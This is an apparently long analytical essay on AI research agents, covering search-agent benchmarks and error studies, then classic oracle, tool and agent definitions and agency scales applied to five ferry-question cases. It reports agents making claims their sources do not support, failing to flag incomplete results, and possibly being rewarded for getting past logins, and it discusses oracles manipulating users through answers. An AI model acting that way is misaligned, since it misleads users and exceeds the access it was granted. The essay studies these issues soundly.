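A model that can search isn't automatically at least as good as one that can't. These models did worse with search, although by Gwern's proof an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can ignore useless results and answer from memory. Part of the drop may be reasonable caution, since a model that finds no support for a guess has some reason to withhold it.

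The researchers then built a new benchmark to prevent models from answering from memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The researchers drew material from six regularly updated databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and filtered out anything widely reported. They also dropped any question that at least one of three people solved within 30 minutes. Separate human solvers scored 30% on the old benchmark and 31% on the new one, which suggests that the new questions are not simply harder to research.

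The eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, down from between 51% and 77% on BrowseComp in the same harness. The drop ranged from 14 percentage points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 36 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0.

Searching still accounts for nearly the whole score on the new questions, where every model scored below 2% from memory. It added at least 26 points for every model, which is close to what it added for MiniMax on the old benchmark, though the two scoring methods differ slightly. Memory inflates BrowseComp scores, and it also seems to help models decide what to search for. But when a model lacks a fact, looking it up makes a large difference, and more thinking can't replace it.

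### Leaked answers

If someone posts a public benchmark's questions with their answers, a copy can also leak into a model's training text or search results, and the model can then repeat the answers without doing the research. BrowseComp comes encrypted, with a marker string that helps developers keep it out of training data. OpenRouter thinks memorization is unlikely to help much, because grading depends on live searches in many steps. MiniMax's score of 44.5% without any searches casts doubt on this, although broad knowledge could produce such a score without a leak.

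New questions reduce the problem. Aji and colleagues tested their questions on seven models without internet access, removed 77 that the models could apparently answer from memory, and released the rest in encoded form. GPT-5.6 Sol scored at most 26.7% on the new questions, compared with 90.4% on BrowseComp, probably mostly because the new questions are harder. They are in 13 languages, and about 64% require something other than text, such as a video or a scanned book. One starts with a street shown in a video about a truck-driving game and ends with a Swiss bank's pay report. In a sample of 30 questions, native speakers solved 15 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 13, only eight of which the native speakers had also solved.

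### Where long runs still fail

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to judge each step in full records of runs, which can show errors that the final answer doesn't. The models tested were mostly small or old by late 2026, so the kinds of error probably apply to newer models better than the error rates do.

On 100 BrowseComp questions, the most common fault was bad querying, meaning searches that were too vague or that repeated a failed search with minor changes. It affected 47 runs by MiroThinker-30B and 41 by GPT-5-mini. On XBench-DS, a set of Chinese search tasks, GPT-5-mini stopped before it had enough evidence in 75 of 100 runs. Its accuracy there was 41%, but the judge found only 19 runs free of error, so at least 22 answers were right despite faulty research.

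Yu and colleagues found other failures when they judged 100 reports from each of two open research systems. One, running on GPT-5, drifted from the user's request in 51 reports, often losing track of constraints or formatting instructions as the context grew. The other, running on Step-3.5-Flash, made claims that its sources didn't support in 80 reports, typically to fill a requested section for which it had found too little information. Saying that the information was missing would have been more useful.

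Models also have trouble abandoning a wrong answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Ganguly (2026) placed a model's own earlier wrong answer in the conversation and then supplied passages containing the right one. A confidently worded wrong answer lowered the open model Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 points. In separate tests with live searching, putting the decisive page at the top of the results often didn't help because the models didn't open it. In 19 of 51 cases, Nemotron had the decisive passage in its context but used up its search budget without answering.

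Questions that ask for every relevant item are even harder. *MExAS* (Wolfson, 2026) tested systems on such questions, using collections of documents from law, medicine and other fields. The best system, running on Claude Opus 5.5, scored 64.4% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed items and wrong ones. Agents built on OpenAI's Codex rarely warned that their lists might be incomplete, even after going through less than half of the collection.

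Vague questions cause errors early in a search. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes a benchmark of 211 ambiguous tasks on which the best of eleven models scored 43.1%. Repeated searching often did worse than guessing, because a model that picks the wrong person or year early can search competently from there and never correct the mistake.

### How strong the pressure is

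The first premise therefore holds up well for obscure or recent facts. It is weaker for questions a model can answer from memory, and for long reports, where the problem is often how the model uses the material it finds.

The second premise is true only within limits of cost and time. In OpenRouter's test, going from one search turn to 25 raised the cost of a question to Claude Opus 5 from 14 to 99 cents and the average time from 48 seconds to nearly two minutes. Many people would pay that much and wait that long for an answer that is right nine times in ten, but simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, don't need that much searching. Developers have added searching to ordinary chat, which suggests that they expect enough users to want it.

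It is less certain that more action follows from this. Gwern himself lists Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as accepting the benefits of agency but still expecting narrow tools to win economically. He also acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow adoption, though he thinks "the pressure will always be there."

The BrowseComp results also give developers a reason to build models that search and read, which is a rather modest kind of action. Claude Opus 5 scored 89.0% when it could send queries and read the extracts that came back, but couldn't open a page or run code. Anthropic measured 90.8% with page fetching, code and a budget of 10 million tokens. The 1.8-point gap is rough because the two tests differ in other ways and OpenRouter's best run covered only 573 of the questions. Still, nearly all of the benefit seems to come from letting the model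 choose its next query. The questions by Aji and colleagues give developers a reason to add tools for video, maps and scanned documents, which are also tools for reading.

This evidence doesn't show whether stronger actions would improve answers further. Aji and colleagues excluded every source that requires payment or a login, so a model could gain nothing on their benchmark by getting past either. But the best source for a user's question may be behind a login. A model that gets in may well give a better answer than one that stops, and a developer who scores only the answer would then be rewarding the model for getting in.

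## Definitions of oracle, tool and agent applied to research runs

Few people would say that a model that gets past a login to find an answer is just answering a question, but it is hard to say at which step it began doing more. Writers on AI safety defined oracles, tools and agents mostly before language models could browse the web, and with far more powerful systems in mind. When applied to research runs, their definitions lead to conflicting classifications, and some don't settle how to classify a run.

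Five cases show where they differ. In each, the user asks the question from the earlier example, whether the Port Ellery ferry costs its county more per passenger than it did ten years before.

- **(a)** The model answers from memory.
- **(b)** Software sends the question to a search engine once and adds the results to the context, and the model answers from them.
- **(c)** The model makes fifty searches and page visits, choosing each one after seeing the earlier results.
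- **(d)** The model does the same, but some of the pages are in accounts that the user has logged in to, such as an email inbox or a newspaper subscription.
- **(e)** The model also emails a transport economist to ask how the county counts its passengers, and uses her reply.

In all five, the user types one question and gets back a few paragraphs of text.

### Oracles

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), define an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They wanted ways to control a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people) whose goals might be flawed. A system that could only answer questions would have fewer ways to do harm, but they thought even this narrow approach presented considerable challenges.

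Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, describe an oracle as a design that restricts "the agent" to no actions besides answering questions. An oracle is therefore an agent with nearly all of its possible actions removed, and a research system could be both. Their main worry was that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate users through the content of their answers. That worry applies to all five cases, but the definition also excludes any other way of affecting the world, and research runs are hard to reconcile with that condition.

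Case (a) is clearly an oracle. For the others, we have to decide what counts as the AI and what counts as answering. In (b), the model receives search results and writes a reply, so the model by itself is still an oracle. The whole product, strictly speaking, is not an oracle, because it sends a query to somebody else's computer. In (c), the model chooses the searches, so we can no longer call it an oracle just by considering it separately from the product.

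If the searches counted as part of answering, the definition of an oracle would lose most of its value for safety. The model in (e) emailed the economist only in order to answer, so it would also count as an oracle. So would a model that emailed every economist in the country to improve its answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied risks from advanced AI, had already argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that answering questions involves more activity than it seems to. If somebody asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't feel you were pursuing a goal, but you turned your head to look at a watch you had bought. Yudkowsky concluded that an oracle needs a goal of answering questions, which leads to other goals, such as acquiring the necessary information. By that reasoning, (c) describes normal question-answering when the facts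 aren't in memory.

He also explained why it is hard to rule out effects on the world. If designers require a system to have no effect except through its answers, the system breaks the rule whenever it runs, because its spinning hard drive moves nearby objects by a minute amount. Such movements don't matter in a product that looks up ferry subsidies, but its designers still have to decide which effects count. For example, (c) can be an oracle only if an entry in the log of the county's web server doesn't count.

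### Karnofsky's tool

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the Singularity Institute had overlooked a safer kind of system, the tool AI. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he apparently introduced the idea in 2011, in a discussion of a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the institute. He developed it in a critique published in May 2012, the relevant part of which is reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

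His example is Google Maps. The software scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can print the route, or change the settings if they don't like it. Because Google Maps doesn't maximize any single quantity across everything it does, tricking users into taking a particular road would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky then describes tools and agents as two sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate the action $A$ that would maximize some parameter $P$, based on an "existing data set D". In symbols,

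$$A^* = \arg\max_A P(A; D)$$

A tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including what $A^*$ is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions scored well. An agent instead executes $A^*$. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can replace the instruction to execute with an instruction to display. Karnofsky believed they could do this with nearly all modern software.

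He distinguished a tool from an oracle, which in the discussions he had seen meant either a hostile AI that people hoped to control by keeping it in a box, or an AI whose designers had somehow made it want to answer helpfully. A tool doesn't want anything, so it doesn't need to be kept in a box.

The part of the definition about goals is less secure than the part about execution. Karnofsky grants that one could fit a utility function, a score for how good each outcome is, to the behaviour of Google Maps or anything else. A comment in *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, an online discussion, argues that if a goal is just a set of states that a process tends to bring about, Google Maps has the goal of arranging the pixels on a screen to show the shortest route. In that sense all five cases have a goal, so we can't use goals to tell them apart.

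A system that produces only words also isn't necessarily a tool in Karnofsky's sense. He says that Watson, IBM's question-answering system, was in "agent mode" when it played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In tool mode, it would have displayed its top candidate answers with their scores instead of speaking one. A quiz answer takes effect as soon as a contestant gives it, whereas a reader can still reject a research report. Even so, a report that gives one conclusion and omits the close alternatives is further from Karnofsky's tool than a list of candidates with scores.

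### Whether enlarging the data breaks the definition

In Karnofsky's first step, the system works from data it already has. A research run begins with too little data and acts to get more. If $D_t$ is the data after step $t$, $a_t$ the action the model chooses from what it knows at $D_{t-1}$, and $o_t$ the result, then

$$D_t = D_{t-1} \cup \{o_t\}$$

In (c), this happens fifty times before the system reports anything. Each time, the model picks the action that looks most useful and software executes it, which matches Karnofsky's instructions for an agent. Only the last step, the report, matches his instructions for a tool.

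Karnofsky had considered something like this. Some people had told him that a tool would need to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data was the kind of thing agents do. He answered that a tool takes its data $D$ as fixed, though it might have "some pre-determined, safe set of simple actions" for collecting more, such as using Google's API (the interface through which programs send Google requests). If other data would help, he wrote, the tool can report what to collect and why. He added that people can give it more autonomy in a particular area over time by dropping steps of human review that have proved unnecessary.

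Case (b) nearly matches his example, so it is a tool. In case (e), a tool would have written "I suggest asking this economist how the county counts passengers" and left the user to decide. Sending the email without asking doesn't fit the definition, unless people had already reviewed enough such proposals to stop checking them.

Case (c) is harder to classify. Karnofsky doesn't say how many simple actions a tool may take, or whether it may use the results of one to choose the next. He explicitly allowed search engine queries, and fifty queries are just fifty uses of that action, so a model that can only search still fits the definition, though loosely. If the model can also open any web address, that action is still simple to describe, but its effect depends on what is at the address. Whether it belongs on a list of safe actions is then a factual question about web pages, which the definition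 doesn't settle.

The developer could also put a research system into literal tool mode by displaying each search the model proposes and waiting for the user to run it, instead of having software run it. This would satisfy Karnofsky completely, but the user would have to run all fifty searches, so his proposal to relax human review gradually is more relevant to research products than his basic definition. OpenAI has described training based on grading the model's final responses, which doesn't by itself show that the model's choices of what to collect are safe enough to go unreviewed.

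Some systems gather information and answer questions in separate phases. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes one that first experiments on the records of a business system by changing a field and checking what else changes. If it edits the quantity in one line of an order and the line's total changes too, a rule probably links the two fields. Later it answers questions from the rules it has collected and can no longer experiment. It fits Karnofsky's definition well while it answers, with the rules as its fixed $D$, but not while it experiments, because it is then enlarging $D$ by altering records. In an ordinary research run, the system can't separate the two phases so neatly, because it often learns what it needs to look up only by reading what it has already found.

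### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky argued mainly that most of the difficulty and danger was in finding a good plan, which both kinds of system must do. He was less concerned with where Karnofsky had drawn the line between displaying and executing.

Karnofsky had sketched a tool as a short program that goes through every possible action, predicts each outcome from a fixed set of data, scores the outcomes and reports the best action. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. He also gave the example of Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in at most 20. People did this by studying the puzzle's deep structure and writing new programs. A system that solves harder problems would have to do the same kind of original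 research, and its plans would depend both on what the user wanted and on which solutions its methods happened to find easily.

He counted four parts of Karnofsky's design that nobody had explained: how the system understands what the user wants, how it predicts consequences, how it finds plans without checking them all, and how it explains the result. He argued that explaining is also a choice among actions, because a system that explains well has to predict what the user will believe after reading each possible explanation and pick one on that basis. A system scored on the user's satisfaction may learn to mislead, while one scored on accuracy may give a correct explanation that is too complicated to check. For instance, it might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people might have no way to verify that the protein would fold as predicted. He wrote that telling the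 system only to make suggestions was "just more English".

In the comments, Karnofsky proposed a more exact version using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. A program would calculate the best policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, and print it in readable form without carrying it out. People could ask what the policy would lead to and adjust the program until the result looked safe. A fixed procedure would print the policy and answer the questions without aiming at any score. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can only be told to optimize its own sensory data, not anything in the outside world, and that calling a policy "optimal" leaves the difficult part of the problem unexplained.

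Current research systems also lack the fixed printing procedure. OpenAI's training grades the responses, so the way the model explains its findings is also a result of optimization. This applies equally to (a) and (c) if the same model writes both answers. Karnofsky trusted a tool's summary because nothing in the tool's instructions aimed at a high score for the summary. We can't rely on that for a model trained this way, though it doesn't follow that the model misleads anyone.

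The reply doesn't settle the five cases, because the planning that worried Yudkowsky could happen in any of them. A sufficiently capable system could answer from memory with a plan that nobody understands, while a weak one could make fifty searches and do nothing worse than waste time. The reply is therefore a strong objection to treating "tool" as a synonym for "safe", but it doesn't show that the distinction between tools and agents is useless. A commenter on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that an advanced tool going wrong would look mostly like an advanced agent going wrong, because the same faulty mathematics would be behind both, but was careful not to deny any difference in safety.

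### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for identifying agents by experiment. Under this test, a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any device could, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

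Kenton and colleagues work through an example with a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the square it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

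and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets so slippery that $p$ falls to 0.25. The mouse would now usually end up on the opposite side from the one it chose, so it should choose left to reach the cheese on the right. A mouse that learns about the ice and switches is an agent. One that keeps going right whatever happens isn't.

The mouse must have some way of finding out about the change, for example over many trials. A thermostat doesn't. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would have produced a different policy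 in a different environment, but the finished policy is frozen and in general isn't an agent.

A research model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, normally stay fixed during a run, so if we apply the remark about frozen policies directly, none of the five cases involves an agent. All five do if we count the training process, because different grading would have produced a different model.

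Kenton and colleagues' reason for classifying humans as agents suggests another reading. Humans usually adapt when they learn that their actions have different consequences, and you can tell them so in ordinary language. You can also tell a language model. If a developer swapped two commands, so that "search" opened a page and "open" ran a search, and explained this in the model's instructions, a capable model would probably swap its commands as well. One could object that the model's policy was always a fixed rule for turning contexts into actions, and that only the context has changed. But the same description could apply to a person's brain at a given moment, and then telling people things would never change their policy either. If the definition is meant to include people, it seems reasonable to count what a model does after it is told about the change.

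This reading does separate (b) from (c). The test can apply to a single choice within a system or to the whole system. In (b), the software would send the same query even if the search engine had started returning useless results, so the query isn't a decision in this sense. In (c), the model would probably change its queries once it noticed the results were useless. The record of a run isn't enough to show this, because a fixed script could have sent the same fifty requests. Somebody would have to change how the tools work and see what the model does.

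Kenton and colleagues also use the test to distinguish what a system tries to influence from what it merely happens to affect. In (c), the fifty requests add a little to the load on some web servers. If each request added twice as much, a model that couldn't detect this would make the same requests, so it wasn't trying to affect the load. In (e), if economists answered only short emails, a model with this information would write a shorter one, so it is trying to influence what the economist does. The two cases differ in what the system aims at, but by this test the model is making decisions in both.

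### How the definitions sort the five cases

Researchers who build these systems now often use a much simpler definition. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on automated research in cosmology, defines an agent as a language model with the context it receives and the tools it can use. The agent chooses its actions one at a time, much as in *ReAct*, but each choice also depends explicitly on a goal and the set of tools.

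By this definition, (c), (d) and (e) are plainly agents, and they differ only in which tools the model has. They count as agents whether or not a person approves their actions, and whether or not those actions change anything outside. Karnofsky used "agent" to mean a system that executes its plan, whereas a tool would show the plan to somebody. The word now often means a model that uses tools in a loop, so two people may agree about everything a research product does even if one calls it an agent and the other calls it a tool.

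The table shows the verdicts, with separate rows where a definition has more than one plausible reading. It covers only the conditions about actions in Karnofsky's definition of a tool, not how the system came to write its summaries.

| Definition | (a) From memory | (b) One fixed search | (c) Fifty chosen steps | (d) User's accounts | (e) Email to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, if only the reply counts as answering | Oracle | Oracle for the model alone, not for the whole product | Not an oracle | Not an oracle | Not an oracle |
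| Oracle, if anything done to answer counts | Oracle | Oracle | Oracle | Oracle | Oracle |
| Karnofsky's tool | Tool | Tool | Tool if every action is on a list of safe ones | Unclear | Not a tool |
| Yudkowsky's reply | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Adaptation, counting training | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Adaptation, frozen policy | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
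| Adaptation within a run, applied to the searches | No searches | Not a decision | Decision | Decision | Decision |
| Model with tools in a loop | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

Definitions that depend on who chooses the next step separate (b) from (c) most clearly. The loop definition is one, and so is the adaptation test when applied within a run. The strict oracle definition also separates them if we look at the model alone. Karnofsky's definition best separates (c) from (e), because it depends on what kinds of action the system may take without asking. The choice of definition therefore depends on whether the reader wants to know if a programmer can predict a run, which is a matter of (b) versus (c), or if the run will email strangers, which is a matter of (c) versus (e).

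None of the definitions handles (d) well. The steps may be the same as in (c), and OpenAI's deep research, for instance, doesn't use the write actions of connected apps. But in (d) the model reads with the user's permissions, and a website may treat its visits as the user's own. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom focused on whether a system acts, and Kenton and colleagues on whether it adapts, so neither definition covers whose authority the system uses. Karnofsky's list of safe actions could take this into account, but someone would have to write separate lists for accounts and public pages.

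### The argument from text-only delivery

Many people would still call (c) a tool for a simple reason, which can be set out as an argument:

1. A system is a tool if people decide whether to act on its output.
2. A research run outputs only a report.
3. So a research run is a tool.

There are good reasons for this view. The county official who asked about the ferry can cut the subsidy, commission a study or ignore the report, but the system can't do any of these things. A librarian who opened fifty books to answer the same question wouldn't have taken over the ferry budget. Even Google Maps needs fresh traffic data, so collecting data behind the display doesn't seem to stop a system from being a tool.

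A system also doesn't need to be a general-purpose agent to do useful work. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that studies of highly capable AI have usually modeled it as a rational agent, a concept first developed as an idealized description of human decision makers. He instead describes general intelligence in terms of AI services. A research run fits the description of a service quite well because it takes on one question, does a limited amount of work and ends with a report.

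The main objection is to the second premise, because a tool call is also an output. In (c), the model produces fifty-one outputs, and the user decides what to do about one of them. Software acts on the other fifty as soon as the model writes them, so by the first premise the system isn't a tool with respect to those fifty.

Case (e) strengthens the objection. The user again receives only a report and decides freely what to do about it, so by the same argument (e) would be a tool. So would a system that bought an expensive dataset with the user's credit card and then reported its findings as text. The features that would classify both systems as tools therefore can't be what makes tools safe. Nor does it help the argument that the model writes only text, because emails and payment instructions are also text.

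Defenders can reply that searches and page visits only gather information. Many websites publish pages for people to read, and opening fifty of them normally requires nobody's approval. The developer can also enforce this limit by making the software accept only search queries and page requests, so that the model can't send an email, whatever it writes. People then still decide which tool calls to allow, but they do so once for a whole kind of action instead of fifty times. This is close to what Karnofsky proposed, and it is a much better argument than the original one.

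But "only gathers information" can describe either the purpose of an action or its effects. The email in (e) was sent only to gather information, yet it took up a stranger's time and told her what the user was working on. If purpose is enough, the reply allows (e) after all. The defender therefore has to mean effects, and the first premise becomes roughly that a system is a tool if people decide whether to act on each of its outputs, or have approved in advance a kind of output that changes nothing important outside the conversation.

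With that premise, (b) is a tool, and so is a version of (c) that can only send queries to a search engine whose behaviour the developer knows. They can also be agents by the loop definition, since the model in (c) still chooses every query. To allow page visits, the developer has to approve requests to millions of sites without knowing how each will respond. The owners of those sites may not have agreed to anything, and the user who reads the finished report can't take back requests the software has already sent.

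## Agency as a matter of degree

A model that makes fifty searches seems more like an agent than one that makes a single search, and less like an agent than one that emails strangers. If every system must be labeled either a "tool" or an "agent", one of these differences is lost. Some researchers therefore reject this choice and measure how much agency a system has along several dimensions.

### Four characteristics

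Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They wanted to anticipate harms from systems whose developers don't fully control their behaviour, and they named four characteristics that tend to increase agency, particularly in combination:

- *Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so.
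- *Directness of impact* is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning* is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

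Their example is compiling a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, chooses and reads the papers, follows up their bibliographies and takes notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic and searches the literature itself, as WebGPT could already do to some extent. We can make this comparison without deciding whether either system is an agent.

The run on the Port Ellery ferry scores high on three of the four characteristics of agency. The user did not specify a method, later steps depended on earlier ones, and training that rewards correct answers provides a measurable objective. Directness of impact is harder to judge. Web servers respond to the model's requests with no person in between, but the report can affect the ferry only if an official acts on it.

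Chan and colleagues also mention factory robots, which work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making. They call such robots autonomous but say they don't have agency. By that reasoning, we can't infer much about a run's agency from the number of unsupervised searches in it unless we also know what the searches affect.

### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also separates autonomy from agency. It defines agency as the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on the available tools, and autonomy as the extent to which developers designed a system to work without its user. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background.

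They define five levels of autonomy by what the user does, and illustrate each level with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | At an obstacle such as a login or paywall |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and browses, and the agent suggests queries and summarizes pages | The user is already in charge |
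| L2 | Collaborator | Both edit the plan and divide the work | The agent tells the user, who decides what to do |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences and feedback | The agent asks for help |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone except where it needs approval or is stuck | The agent asks for login details and skips articles it can't open |
| L5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can only watch or switch it off | The agent keeps trying solutions or changes its approach |

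The model, its tools and the request are the same at every level. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, and that a very capable model can operate at a low level of autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user.

The scale is useful for describing how much a user can intervene, but it doesn't separate all five test cases. The user has the same role in (c) and (e), so both get the same level. The economist who receives the email in (e) isn't the user, so her involvement doesn't affect the rating.

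### Rating the five cases

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a scheme that also covers effects on the world. They grade systems from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction. *Efficacy* is the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment. *Goal complexity* ranges from pursuing a single goal directly to balancing and ordering many subgoals. *Generality* is the range of tasks and subjects the system can handle.

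The efficacy grade combines the size of a system's impact with the kind of environment it acts in. Their grid of grades is equivalent to

$$E = i + j$$

where $i$ is 1 for a constrained impact, 2 for an intermediate one and 3 for a comprehensive one. The value of $j$ is 0 in a simulation, 1 in a "mediated" environment, where the system affects the world only through people, and 2 in a physical environment. A system that can only observe gets $E = 0$ everywhere.

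Two of the systems Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated are good reference points for research runs, which they didn't rate. ChatGPT-3.5, which only chatted, got 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools got 3, 3, 4 and 3 on the same four measures. The ratings below use the same definitions for the five ways of answering the ferry question.

| Case | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
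|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) From memory | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| (b) One fixed search | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| (c) Fifty chosen steps | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| (d) User's accounts | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| (e) Email to expert | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Case (a) is the same arrangement as ChatGPT-3.5, so it gets the same ratings. The search in (b) adds no agency, because software runs it automatically and the model has no further choices to make.

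In (c), autonomy rises to 4, the grade for a system that can perform all its tasks independently in certain circumstances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a 3, the grade for a system that still needs a person's input for critical decisions. The model in (c) gets no such input between the question and the report, and it decides for itself when the evidence is sufficient. Goal complexity also rises to 4 because the order of the subgoals matters, as it did with the state review in the worked example.

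Efficacy stays at 2 in (c) because the model's report can influence a reader. The model's own reading counts as observation. In (e), the model operates an email system and contacts somebody outside the conversation, which is closer to the computer operations that helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet get a 3. A 3 for (e) is open to dispute, since the email also has its effect through a person and could count as a constrained impact in a mediated environment, which would be a 2.

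Generality has the same rating in every row because the model is the same. A model from late 2026 might merit a 4, but that rating would also apply to every row.

A research run therefore scores high on the dimensions that describe how it works and fairly low on those that describe what it is meant to change. Most of the increase comes between (b) and (c), where the model begins to choose its own steps, and efficacy increases only with the email. Cases (c) and (d) have identical ratings because none of the four dimensions covers whose permissions a system is using, so a fifth would be needed to address concerns about a model reading a private inbox.

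### What makes a run a project

Autonomy and goal complexity also help explain why some runs feel more like projects than lookups, where a project is work whose structure the user didn't supply. Five features seem relevant: subgoals the user didn't state, a plan that changes, notes carried forward, delegated work, and a decision about when enough has been done.

A passenger might ask a model when the last ferry leaves and get an answer two seconds later, after a single search. A county official might ask it in the evening whether the county should keep the ferry, and want a report by morning.

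For the passenger, the model's only subgoal is to find the timetable, which is hardly different from the request. For the official, it might decide to compare other counties' ferries, price a replacement bus and check the boat's age. The official didn't ask for any of these and might not have chosen them. Similarly, the L5 agent that Feng and colleagues sketch writes its own research questions, revises them as it reads, and downloads datasets to help answer them. Choosing subgoals is probably the most important mark of agency for safety, because a subgoal can involve people and websites that the user never thought about.

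The two-second search has no plan that the model could revise, although rewording a failed query is a very small revision. The overnight run will almost certainly need larger revisions. For example, if no comparable ferry publishes its accounts, the model has to find another way to judge the cost.

Notes are a weaker sign of agency. One search result fits easily in the context, while a long run may need summaries or a separate document, such as the running document in Feng and colleagues' sketch. But a model with a large enough context could do the same overnight work without notes. Delegation is also a weaker sign, because one model could do all the overnight run's comparisons in turn instead of giving each to a subagent. Early versions of Anthropic's research system started dozens of subagents for simple queries, but that didn't turn those queries into projects.

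The model can stop working on the passenger's request once it finds a current timetable. No single document settles whether the county should keep its ferry, so the model has to judge when further reading is no longer worthwhile. A run that hits a preset limit before the model makes that judgment lacks this sign of agency, even if the run is very long.

Setting unstated subgoals, changing the plan and deciding to stop are choices about the work, while notes and delegation mostly help manage its size. Duration is therefore a poor test of whether a run is a project. A script that downloads ten thousand pages from a fixed list may run all night without involving any of these choices. The eight-call run on the cost of the ferry involved all of them on a small scale, so being a project is also a matter of degree.

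### Whether the ratings depend on the judge

One objection to these schemes is that two careful people could rate the same system differently, for example on efficacy in case (c). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme has no clear place for live computer systems such as web servers. A web server isn't a simulation, the model doesn't reach it through a person, and it isn't what they mean by a physical environment, which contains tangible objects. A judge who treats page requests as a direct effect on the world could reasonably give (c) a 3.

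Different scales also use the same words and numbers differently. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the "consultant" at L3. On an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes, the AI is the "consultant" at level 2, and only a fully autonomous AI, at level 5, is an "agent". The compendium therefore adds that most AI agents aren't fully autonomous.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five user-role levels to 30 products. It gives regular chat as an example of L1 and deep research as an example of L3 to L5. At L3 the system regularly consults its user, while at L5 the user can only watch. The range partly reflects real differences between products and settings, so "deep research" has no single rating.

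The index provides some evidence that people can agree. At least one independent reviewer checked each entry, and discrepancies arose in only 37 of 1,350 fields, or about 2.7%. However, many of the 1,350 fields record details such as prices and places of incorporation, so the overall figure doesn't show how well people agree about autonomy.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with an "assisted evaluation". The evaluators first run an agent on a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a required score $T$, they allow approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds. If $q(\ell)$ is its score with the help available at level $\ell$, its level is

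$$L = \max\{\ell : q(\ell) \ge T\}$$

This makes the judgment more systematic, but somebody still has to choose $T$. Suppose a research system scores 55% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with consultation. It is L5 if $T$ is 50%, L4 if $T$ is 65%, and L3 if $T$ is 80%. The procedure also measures how much help a system needs to succeed, which depends partly on its capability. Feng and colleagues defined autonomy as a design choice that can be separate from capability, so the test doesn't quite measure autonomy as they defined it.

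These problems make exact ratings unreliable, but they matter less for comparisons. A judge who gives (c) a 3 for efficacy can still explain why, and someone who disagrees knows which assumption to challenge. It is harder to find the source of the disagreement when the judge only calls (c) an "agent".

### Whether the dimensions add up

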